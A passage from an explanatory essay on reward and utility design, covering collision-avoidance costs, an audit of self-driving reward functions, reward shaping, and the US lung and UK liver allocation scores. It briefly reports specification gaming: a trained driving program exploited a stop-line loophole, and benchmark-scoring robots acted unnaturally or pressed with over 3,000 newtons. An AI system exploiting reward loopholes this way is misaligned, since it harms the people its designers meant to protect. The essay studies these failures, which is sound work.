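If γ(t) is below 1, later rewards count for less. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of this form.

### A second false alarm

Suppose a pilot thinks one false alarm on a flight has a cost of 1 but two have a cost of 3, because the crew will stop trusting the system after the second. Let t be a false alarm, A a remainder of the flight with no false alarms, and B a remainder with one. An even chance of "t, then A" or "B alone" gives one false alarm either way, so the average cost is 1. An even chance of "t, then B" or "A alone" gives either two false alarms or none, so the average cost is 1.5. The pilot prefers the first gamble, so her preferences violate the axiom for a simple sum, and no fixed cost per false alarm can represent them.

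Multiplying costs by 2 after the first false alarm would give the right totals for one and two false alarms. But it would also double the cost of every other later event, including a near-collision, and that doubling does not match what the pilot wants.

The better fix is to record in the state whether the flight has already had a false alarm. The first false alarm can then cost 1 and the second 2, while each cost depends only on the current state and action. ACAS X also includes the current advisory in its state, because without it the system could not distinguish a reversal from a first alert. Likewise, a ban on second reversals works only if the system records the first.

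The same repair works for any utility function on finite histories if the state contains everything that has happened so far. But the calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Adding one yes-or-no fact doubles the early model's 8.7 million states to about 17.5 million. Adding a record of whether an alert was on in each of the last 40 seconds would multiply the original number by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Designers therefore have to decide which facts about the past matter enough to keep.

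If the state is fixed, some tasks have no suitable reward function. Suppose an airline wants the system to give the same advice in two similar situations, but does not mind whether that advice is to climb or descend. A reward function that makes climbing in both and descending in both the best policies must make the two actions equally good in each situation. Climbing in one and descending in the other is then just as good, which the airline wanted to avoid. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist and provides efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function for a given task or determine that none exists.

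### Utility functions on whole histories

Another option is to give up step rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. The original AIXI uses a very general method to predict its surroundings and maximises its expected total reward. Their version can maximise any continuous utility function on whole histories, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists. Its calculations are far beyond what a collision avoidance system could do in flight.

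Some of the hypotheses the more general agent uses make predictions for a while and then stop. Adding up rewards had automatically settled how to treat this, but the more general agent has to address it. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations, that the agent might die at that point or that it does not know what comes next.

One of their examples shows why the interpretation matters. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. If nothing counts after the history ends, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the agent instead ignored the missing predictions and assumed that rewards would continue, always choosing the risky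 action would be worth 2. An agent that simply adds up rewards behaves as if the first interpretation were correct, and assigns zero utility to every step after death. Its designer would have to add a penalty for death to make the agent treat it as worse than receiving nothing.

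## Reward functions for self-driving cars

A collision avoidance system has to keep aircraft apart without alerting pilots too often, so its costs fit in a short table. A car has to do many more things at once. Researchers often train driving programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to collect as much total reward as it can. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) audited the reward functions in 19 research papers that used this method. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers had left out. Their findings do not describe the cars that companies now run on public roads.

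### What a drive should achieve

Knox and colleagues list factors that a reward function for driving might include: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The people affected include passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians and residents. The right weight for each group's interests may vary by region and manufacturer, so one reward function may not suit every car.

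Some of these attributes are hard to define. If progress is the share of the route the car has covered, a taxi service that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather have the second service for their own commutes. A passenger's experience is even harder to define, because a car that brakes late but safely can still frighten people.

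The attributes also come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all to money, and note that US transport officials valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a death costs $11.60. Once every attribute is in dollars, the designer can add them up without further weights, but still has to find out what people would pay to avoid a frightening stop.

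### Eight checks

The audit applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the function reward a style of driving rather than a result? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
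| Risk tolerance | How many crashes would it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes | Does it reward behaviour nobody wanted? | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out something that matters? | All 10 did |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | No total given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
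| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 did |

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both reward totals for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

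One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for being entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. A car that covers half of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 km/h and then crashes in the wrong lane scores

500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501,

while a parked car scores 0. Wrecking the car costs as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Another of the seven deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but also 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so a second there costs as much as ten collisions.

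All seven functions still rank a completed trip above a crash. CARLA's function gives a completed trip 1,003, so a program that can drive safely scores higher by doing so. The wrong ranking matters when the program cannot drive safely, because setting out then still scores higher than not setting out.

### The indifference probability of a reward function

The other two functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues examined how much risk each function allowed. They used the indifference probability in reverse. An analyst normally asks a person for this probability and calculates a utility from it. A reward function already assigns values to the outcomes, so an analyst can calculate the probability from those values and ask whether people would agree with it.

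Suppose a completed 10 km trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway −90. If the car completes the trip with probability *p*, the function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9.

On a scale from 0 for the crash to 1 for the completed trip, staying parked has a utility of 0.9. At the indifference point the car completes nine trips for every one that ends in a crash, and the crashed trip covers half the distance. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate the distance per collision as

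(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km.

This function gives a higher score to a car that crashes every 100 km than to one that stays parked. For driving to outscore parking only when the car travels more than 2,000 km per collision, the designer would have to set the reward for a crash to −1,995.

The two published functions were much more lenient than the example. One, for crossing junctions, allowed a collision every 0.11 km. The other, for LeTS-Drive, a system that drives through crowds, allowed one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. They estimated the crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's risk by 37. LeTS-Drive's function, the strictest of the nine, allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as that estimate. The other seven functions scored a crash above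 staying parked, so they set no minimum safety standard, although one of them was for a racing video game and should not have to meet real safety standards.

The figure for LeTS-Drive is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how long a parked car is scored. The reward function penalizes time and acceleration but gives no reward for arriving, so a parked car scores worse than a completed trip only because its time penalties keep accumulating. Knox and colleagues used a cutoff of 120 seconds. A cutoff of 240 seconds would lower the result to about 0.42 km, and one of 60 seconds would raise it to about 3.2 km. With a cutoff below about 31 seconds, a parked car would score better than one that completed the trip, so a car maximizing the function would never drive. Adding a reward for arriving would remove this dependence on the cutoff.

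The indifference point also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained programs in simulated traffic on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where copies of the same program controlled the moving vehicles. Each car earned 0.25 for every waypoint it reached, up to eight per trip. At the strictest setting, it lost 2 for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second. Apart from some small rewards for driving style, a completed trip was worth 2, a crash halfway −1 and staying parked about 0. The indifference point between driving and staying parked was therefore one collision per trip length, or roughly every 400 metres.

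Even so, one of their two programs hit other vehicles only 15 times in all its runs on three sets of test routes. Sisask and colleagues also cite Gigaflow, an earlier system with similar rewards, which drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between crashes or departures from the road. At the Tartu simulator's strictest setting, any collision also ends the run, so the program loses any later rewards.

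A crash penalty that is too small does the most harm when safety conflicts with other goals. In the 10 km example, arriving is worth 100 more than crashing, so the car would accept an extra 1% chance of a crash in return for anything worth more than 1, such as a bonus of 2 for a quicker trip. It would also set out in fog that caused a crash on one trip in twenty, when most people would want it to stay parked.

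### Would a heavier penalty leave the car parked?

Researchers have a practical reason for light crash penalties. A program that has just started learning may crash on half its trips. In the 10 km example, it would average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 by driving and 0 by staying parked. It would learn to stay parked and never get the experience it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can begin with a program that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty as the program improves. If the crash penalty is only 5 at first, the inexperienced program averages 2.5 and keeps driving. Once it crashes on only one trip in a thousand, the designer can raise the penalty to 1,995, and driving still averages about 8. The light penalty temporarily helps the program learn, while the final one expresses what the designer wants. A single light penalty has to serve both purposes,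 and it becomes less appropriate as the car gets better. The reply is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues left it to later research to show that the method works for driving.

Designers still worry that a self-driving car will learn to stay parked. Partly for this reason, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives progress a high priority. Its reward function gives up to 1 for reaching the goal and deducts between 0.5 and 1 for a collision, depending on speed, with the same multiplier on both. On those two terms alone, a trip with equal chances of earning the full goal reward and crashing at full speed has the same expected value as staying still. The function also penalizes getting dangerously close to other vehicles, and the paper reports 21% fewer collisions on average than with other reward functions at simulated junctions without traffic lights. A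 reward function can therefore perform better than others without setting an acceptable level of risk.

### Rewarding a style of driving

A car that gets a reward only when it arrives has little to learn from at first. Reward shaping gives it extra rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results. The audited papers include rewards for overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles, and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel and, in one paper, having the turn signal on.

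These behaviours are means to good driving, but they sometimes conflict with it. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The racing program missed the best racing line partly because, as its developers acknowledged, "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

A genuine objective can also discourage a useful manoeuvre. Saving fuel is a reason not to accelerate, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. With sensible weights, the car accelerates anyway, because a collision is much worse than a little wasted fuel. But when a car gives up some safety to stay in the centre of the lane, people lose something they want in exchange for something they don't value for its own sake.

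Shaping can also change how much risk is acceptable under the reward function. Suppose the designer of the 10 km example adds 1 for every kilometre covered, to speed up learning. A completed trip is now worth 20, a crash halfway −85 and staying parked still 0. The indifference probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.81, and the acceptable distance per collision falls from 95 km to 47.5 km, which halves the safety standard.

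### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the car moves from s to s′. Over a whole trip, all the terms in the middle cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(sₙ)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀).

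If every final state has a potential of 0, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total. That depends only on where the car started, so it cannot change which policy is best. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the result still holds.

In the example, the potential could be the number of kilometres of the route that the car has completed. The car gains 1 for each kilometre and loses the sum of these gains when the trip ends, whether it arrives or crashes. The totals are again 10, −90 and 0, but the learner gets feedback during the trip. A car that drove in circles would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out. A designer could treat lane position similarly, so that a car loses reward when it swerves around a pedestrian and regains it when it returns to the centre.

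None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping explained which rewards were shaping and which expressed the real objective, and none discussed a guarantee of this kind. The practice continues in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose reward function deducts points at every step for distance from the lane centre, and in work by Sisask and colleagues, who reward staying near it.

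### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

Sisask and colleagues found a loophole in their own reward function. It penalises a car for crossing a stop line while the light is red, but on their map the line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the program learned to drive around the line in the oncoming lane. They inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this behaviour. Most of the rest happened because the test simulator applied a stricter rule than the one they had used in training.

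They also left out an attribute, giving no penalty for driving past a stop or yield sign, because their map of Tartu does not distinguish the two and yield signs are much more common there. Without that penalty, the program usually stopped at stop signs on the test routes only when another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was no vehicle to give way to. In another 24% the program gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it created a dangerous situation.

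All ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined omitted attributes on their own list. They concede that this judgment is subjective, since researchers have not agreed on a complete list. Reward functions often omit comfort, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites nine papers that do so.

A reward function can include every attribute and still not combine them sensibly. The junction function in the audit deducts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting for 200 seconds lowers the score as much as crashing. The training runs end within a minute, so the problem would not appear in them. But on a longer drive, a car that would otherwise wait more than 200 seconds behind a fallen tree could get a better score by driving into it.

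A reward function can also count the same outcome twice, as when penalties for collisions and for repair bills both cover damage to the car. Deleting the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear, and deleting the collision penalty would leave out injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest dividing the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the car, then dropping the last part.

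### Trial and error

Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had chosen attributes, trained a program, watched it drive, and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied. The designers of ACAS X tuned their costs in much the same way.

A reward function tuned by trial and error may suit only the conditions in which it was tuned. A penalty that works for a program after one day of training may fail after ten, when the program has become better at finding loopholes. The tuning also favours whichever learning method the designers used, which makes comparisons with other methods unfair. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards, and when watching the car teaches the designers something about what they want. For instance, if a car brakes in a way that frightens people, the designers may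 realise they left out comfort.

Such problems are harder to find when papers leave out details. Only one of the ten papers gave its full reward function, the length of its time steps, how it discounted later rewards and what ended a run. Without the step length, for example, readers can't tell whether a penalty of 0.1 per step comes to 1 per second, as it does if steps last a tenth of a second, or 0.1 per second, as it does if they last a second.

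Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward functions as code, trains a simulated robot on them, and revises the code based on the results. The best of these systems score well on benchmarks. Nine of 67 policies for humanoid robots earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers watched the robots and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are very few, but that much force is clearly unacceptable. These robots were not driving, though a car's designer could make the same mistake by trusting a score that omits something important.

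The force of the robot's hand was also hard to see on video, which is a problem for methods that use a model's judgment of images as a reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses vision-language models to assess driving scenes and combines their assessments with data on the vehicle's state, which should help with quantities such as speed that are hard to judge from a picture.

### Choosing weights later, or ranking objectives

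Some researchers now postpone the choice of weights until after training. Sisask and colleagues give each simulated car random weights and supply most of them to the program as inputs, so one program learns many driving styles. For testing, they set all the penalty weights to their maximum. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) similarly trains on random weights and then fixes them at a "careful-driver" setting. A designer can compare several styles without retraining, much as the designers of ACAS X compared alert rates, but still has to decide how carefully the car should drive.

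Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, try to avoid weights by ranking objectives by priority, so that a lower one matters only when the available actions are about equally good on the higher ones. A strict ranking violates continuity, and they point out that it could keep a car stationary to gain a negligible increase in its distance from other vehicles. They therefore treat small differences in safety as ties, and report fewer collisions in CARLA than with two standard methods. But someone still has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, and that decision, like a choice of weights, determines how much safety can be traded for other objectives.

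*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a way to evaluate a reward function by measuring how closely the preferences it implies match a person's. The measure compares preferences between distributions of possible trajectories, so it can test attitudes to risk as well as the ranking of single drives. It is only as reliable as the person's answers, which limits its use for rare crashes because few people have clear intuitions about very small probabilities.

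### What Waymo discloses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has described its objectives in general terms. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company trains its large driving models to be "safe, comfortable, and compliant" and uses rewards and penalties in simulation. A separate AI system called the Critic checks for poor driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes.

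In addition to rewards, Waymo uses another system to check each path the car proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This system acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It works more like ACAS X's ban on repeated reversals than like a penalty that enough progress could outweigh. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) also lists twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes to its software, vehicles or service areas.

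Neither of Waymo's posts about its AI gives the size of any reward or penalty, so outsiders cannot calculate how much crash risk the training allows. The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That record matters more to the public than the weights do, but outsiders cannot infer the weights from it, because Gigaflow's results suggest that a program can drive very safely even when the penalty for a crash is small.

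Published weights would also show whether the objective includes harm to animals, which crash statistics for people leave out. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that a few deadly incidents involving pets prompted Waymo to explain more about its technology. Waymo says it wants its cars to be safe, but it has not published how much reward, if any, a car loses in training for hitting a dog.

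## The score that ranks patients for donated lungs in the United States

Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, has ranked patients for donated lungs in the United States by a composite allocation score out of 100. The weights used in the score are public. When lungs become available, a computer scores every medically suitable patient. The local procurement organisation offers the lungs to the highest scorer first. If that patient's doctors decline, the offer goes to the next-highest scorer.

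The previous rules sorted patients into 36 classes and ranked them within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) points out that a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much less urgent one at 249 miles, because a boundary lay at 250. Under the new system, an extra mile lowers a patient's score by a fraction of a point.

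### Goals, weights and formula

The score has five goals, which the OPTN divides into eight attributes.

| Goal | Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Weight since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | Expected days alive in the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage | Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
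| | Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| | Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Patient access | Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| | Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Efficient placement | Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the formula. Each patient has a rating R between 0 and 1 on each attribute, and the score is

W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₈R₈,

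where the Ws are the weights. This is the additive form from Keeney's theorem, so a patient's points for one attribute never depend on the others.

The rating for survival after transplant is the expected number of days alive, divided by the 1,826 days in five years. The rating for urgency is

(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24,

where d is the expected number of days alive in the next year without a transplant. Losing one expected day adds about 0.2 points for a patient with 10 days left, but only 0.015 for a patient with 300. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve as a matter of equity. A lost day takes away a quarter of the remaining time for someone who can wait four days and a hundredth for someone who can wait 100.

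Because the formula uses only the average, it gives some very different patients the same rating. Someone with an even chance of dying tomorrow or surviving the year has about 183 expected days, as does someone who is certain to die after 183 days, so both get a rating of 0.17. If the OPTN rated each possible outcome and then averaged the ratings, the first patient would get about 0.5.

The weights also imply exchange rates between factors. Being under 18 earns a patient as many points as 1,461 extra days of expected life after a transplant, and having donated an organ earns as many points as 365 extra days.

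### Two patients and one donor

Suppose a donor with type O blood dies in a hospital 40 nautical miles from Ana and 700 from Ben, two hypothetical patients waiting for lungs. Without a transplant, Ana can expect to live 250 of the next 365 days and Ben 120. With one, Ana can expect to live 1,400 days of the next five years and Ben 1,350. Both are adults with type O blood, no antibodies that would make a match harder to find, and a height rating of 0.1, and neither has donated an organ. The table uses the current distance scale with both the old and new weights.

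| | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Ana, old weights | Ben, old weights | Ana, new weights | Ben, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.073 | 0.320 | 1.83 | 8.00 | 1.73 | 7.55 |
| Survival | 0.767 | 0.739 | 19.17 | 18.48 | 18.10 | 17.46 |
| Biological disadvantage | equal | equal | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| Distance | 0.984 | 0.550 | 9.84 | 5.50 | 14.76 | 8.25 |
| **Total** | | | **36.3** | **37.5** | **39.8** | **38.5** |

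If the weight on distance rises from 10 to 15, the first offer goes to Ana instead of Ben, even though nothing about either patient has changed.

The actual reform of May 2026 favoured Ana even more than the table suggests, because the OPTN also replaced the distance scale. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both versions. On the 2023 scales, Ben would have led by 3.4 points at the old weight and by 2.0 points at the new weight of 15. Between 400 and 1,000 miles, an extra 100 miles used to subtract the same number of points as 15 expected days of life after a transplant would add. It now subtracts the equivalent of 116 days. The penalty for distance in that range therefore rose more than sevenfold, although the weight rose by half.

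### The public comparison exercise

To set the 2023 weights, the OPTN's lung committee started with an exercise using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare attributes two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Software treats these ratings as ratios between weights. If someone rates survival twice as important as urgency and urgency three times as important as distance, they should, to be consistent, rate survival six times as important as distance. The weights are then 60% for survival, 30% for urgency and 10% for distance.

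People are rarely so consistent. If this participant answers 4 instead of 6, the software puts all the ratios in a table A and finds the weights w that solve

Aw = λw

for the largest possible λ. The result is about 56%, 32% and 12%. With perfectly consistent answers, λ equals the number of attributes, so any excess measures the inconsistency.

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital staff and 31% were patients or relatives. Those who finished in one session took eight minutes on average. The table compares the results, which count six groups of participants equally, with the weights the committee eventually chose.

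| | Public exercise | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 22% | 20% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% |
| Urgency | 18% | 25% |
| Biological disadvantage | 18% | 15% |
| Previous organ donors | 11% | 5% |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 10% |

The averages hide strong disagreement over how to weigh urgency against survival, with some patients and some hospital staff choosing extreme values in each direction. Of the weight shared between urgency and survival, the general public gave urgency 36% and hospital staff gave it 56%. The scoring formula then in use gave it 67%.

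### Simulations and the committee's choice

The committee asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, to simulate ten sets of weights in two rounds, rather than simply adopting the public's weights. Researchers at MIT also calculated how much each goal could gain from a higher weight, and found that raising the weight given to children above 30% would not benefit them further. These are some of the second-round results that Miller and Alcorn report.

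| Rules | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| Urgency and survival equal, placement 10% | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| Urgency and survival equal, placement 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
| Urgency double survival, placement 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |
| Urgency double survival, placement 20% | 247 | 23.86% | 245 |

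The committee gave urgency and survival equal weights and gave placement 10%. Doubling the weight on urgency relative to survival would have prevented another 29 deaths on the waiting list but led to about three more deaths within two years for every 1,000 transplants. These figures don't show whether the committee chose well, because they cover only two years and the committee wanted the score to count survival over five. But a table like this does show how a weight would affect patients, which nobody can work out just from an opinion about how important each factor is.

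### Criticisms of the AHP

Decision analysts object that participants in the AHP judge which attribute is more important without being told how much of each is at stake, so they have to imagine the ranges. The lung project showed how much a weight can depend on the range. Researchers who inferred weights from past allocation decisions found that distance had 81% of the total. Alcorn explains that this figure came from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With realistic distances, the weight was far lower.

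The scale from 1 to 9 is also arbitrary. When someone calls survival "strongly" more important than distance, the software treats this answer as meaning that survival's weight should be exactly five times as large, although the person did not say that.

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear also showed in 1983 that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others, a problem called rank reversal. In Saaty's original method, an option's score on an attribute is its share of the total for all the options. Suppose urgency and survival have equal weight, and Carla has 3 units of urgency and 2 of survival while Dev has 1 and 5. Carla's shares are 3/4 and 2/7, which average 0.52, and Dev's average is 0.48. Then a third patient exactly like Carla joins the list. Carla's shares fall to 3/7 and 2/9, which average 0.33, while Dev averages 0.35 and moves ahead of her. James Dyer argued in 1990 that rankings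 from this procedure are arbitrary.

Saaty and other defenders replied that an extra copy of an option can be a good reason to change one's ranking, since people often value rarity. For cases where it isn't, they offered a version of the method with fixed rating scales. The lung score uses fixed scales, so a new patient cannot reverse the order of two others. This avoids Dyer's objection, but the objections about ranges and the scale from 1 to 9 still apply.

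Miller and Alcorn defend the method as an approachable way to get detailed opinions from many people. UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network, wanted to separate clinical questions from ethical ones, and an exercise open to patients suits the ethical ones. The strongest point in the method's favour is that the committee treated the results as advice. In October 2020, committee members also discussed "exchange rates" before repeating the exercise themselves (OPTN, 2020). Asking whether 100 miles should count for as much as 116 days of life is much closer to Keeney's method, and it would have been worth asking the 196 participants such questions too.

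### Effects since 2023

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early research, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since the score began. It is less clear how much of this the score caused. In November 2025, a representative of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, argued that the improvements could not be attributed to the score alone.

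Patients with type O blood did worse at first. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of all donors, while patients with other blood types can accept type O lungs and some others. The old rules gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplants for type O patients fell after the score removed this priority, and that the simulations had underestimated the effect. In September 2023 the OPTN rescaled the points for blood type and gave type O patients the full 5 points.

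The shape of the rating scale strongly affects how many points a patient receives. On the steep curve that the OPTN still uses for antibodies, a patient who cannot accept lungs from half of all donors earns only 9% of the available points. A committee could agree on a fair weight for biological disadvantage and still, by choosing a steep scale, give type O patients almost none of those points.

The change in May 2026 had a different motive. Procurement organisations were increasingly skipping patients on the list to place organs faster, which HRSA said happened with about 15% of lungs in 2024. The OPTN's board told the lung committee to consider ways to simplify allocation and get organisations to follow the list. Twelve members of the committee voted to leave the score alone while they monitored the problem, which was already shrinking (committee minutes, OPTN 2025). When asked which change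 they would choose if they had to, nine picked the 15% weight and three abstained. Simulations suggested this weight would cut the median distance by about 100 miles and slightly increase waiting-list deaths, though the increase was within the margin of error. Three days later the board adopted the 15% weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (board minutes, OPTN 2025).

The measure expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposes it, saying that skipping had already fallen to its earlier level by the time of the vote and that the new weights could harm type O patients and others who are hard to match (ISHLT, 2026). Its case is persuasive on the evidence available in November 2025. The weight on distance was supposed to express how much efficiency matters compared with patients' needs, but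 the board raised it to make staff follow the list, when enforcing the list would have been more direct.

Lungs were the first organ to get such a score and still the only one at the time of the vote. The OPTN had paused work on scores for other organs, and board members discussed whether changing the lung score would help restart that work. The society suspects that HRSA's concerns about those other scores influenced the decision on lungs.

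### Britain's liver score

The United Kingdom has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a single objective since 2018. Its transplant benefit score estimates how much longer a patient would live over the next five years with the offered liver than without it. The American lung score instead adds points for urgency to points for survival after transplant, so a patient can earn points for a long life after transplant even if they would live nearly as long without one. A participant in the American exercise objected that the difference between survival with and without a transplant is what matters.

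The five-year limit has a large effect on who benefits. Here are two invented patients:

| | Aged 35 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, without a transplant | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Years alive in the next five, with one | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **0.7** | **2.2** |
| Total years of life left, without a transplant | 8 | 2.5 |
| Total years of life left, with one | 33 | 12 |
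| **Benefit over a lifetime** | **25** | **9.5** |

The older patient ranks first under the five-year objective, but the younger one ranks first under a lifetime objective. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues argued in 2024 that the British scheme systematically disadvantages younger patients in this way. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

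The official defence rests on overall results. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, and several liver specialists reported in 2024 that deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients were surviving longer after joining the list. Those gains are real, but the complaint still stands because total deaths can fall while young adults wait longer. A short horizon is reasonable in one respect, since doctors can predict survival over five years much better than over thirty. That uncertainty justifies caution about the size of the younger patient's advantage, but it doesn't justify setting the advantage to zero.

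The lung score also counts only the first five years of survival after a transplant, but it separately gives children 18.89 points. A patient who joins the list at 25 gets neither those points nor any credit for the decades they might live after the fifth year.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The lung and liver scores reflect what committees think should count. Neither includes how much a patient wants a transplant or what risks the patient would take to get one. An alternative is to combine the patients' own utilities, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to do it. He made three assumptions:

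- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The preferences used to choose for the group satisfy them too.
- If every person finds two lotteries equally good, the group's preferences also rank them equal.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

If the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

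In outline, the proof starts from the third assumption, which implies that the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two. The group's must be halfway as well, because the group also maximises expected utility. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant, always behaves this way.

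The second assumption is the most controversial. If Ana and Ben would gain equally from a transplant and have equal weights, the sum is the same whether the lungs go to Ana outright or a coin toss decides between them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of the assumption can count the procedure's fairness as part of the outcome, but, as with Allais's choices, someone who can redescribe outcomes freely can justify any choice.

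### Sen and Weymark's objection

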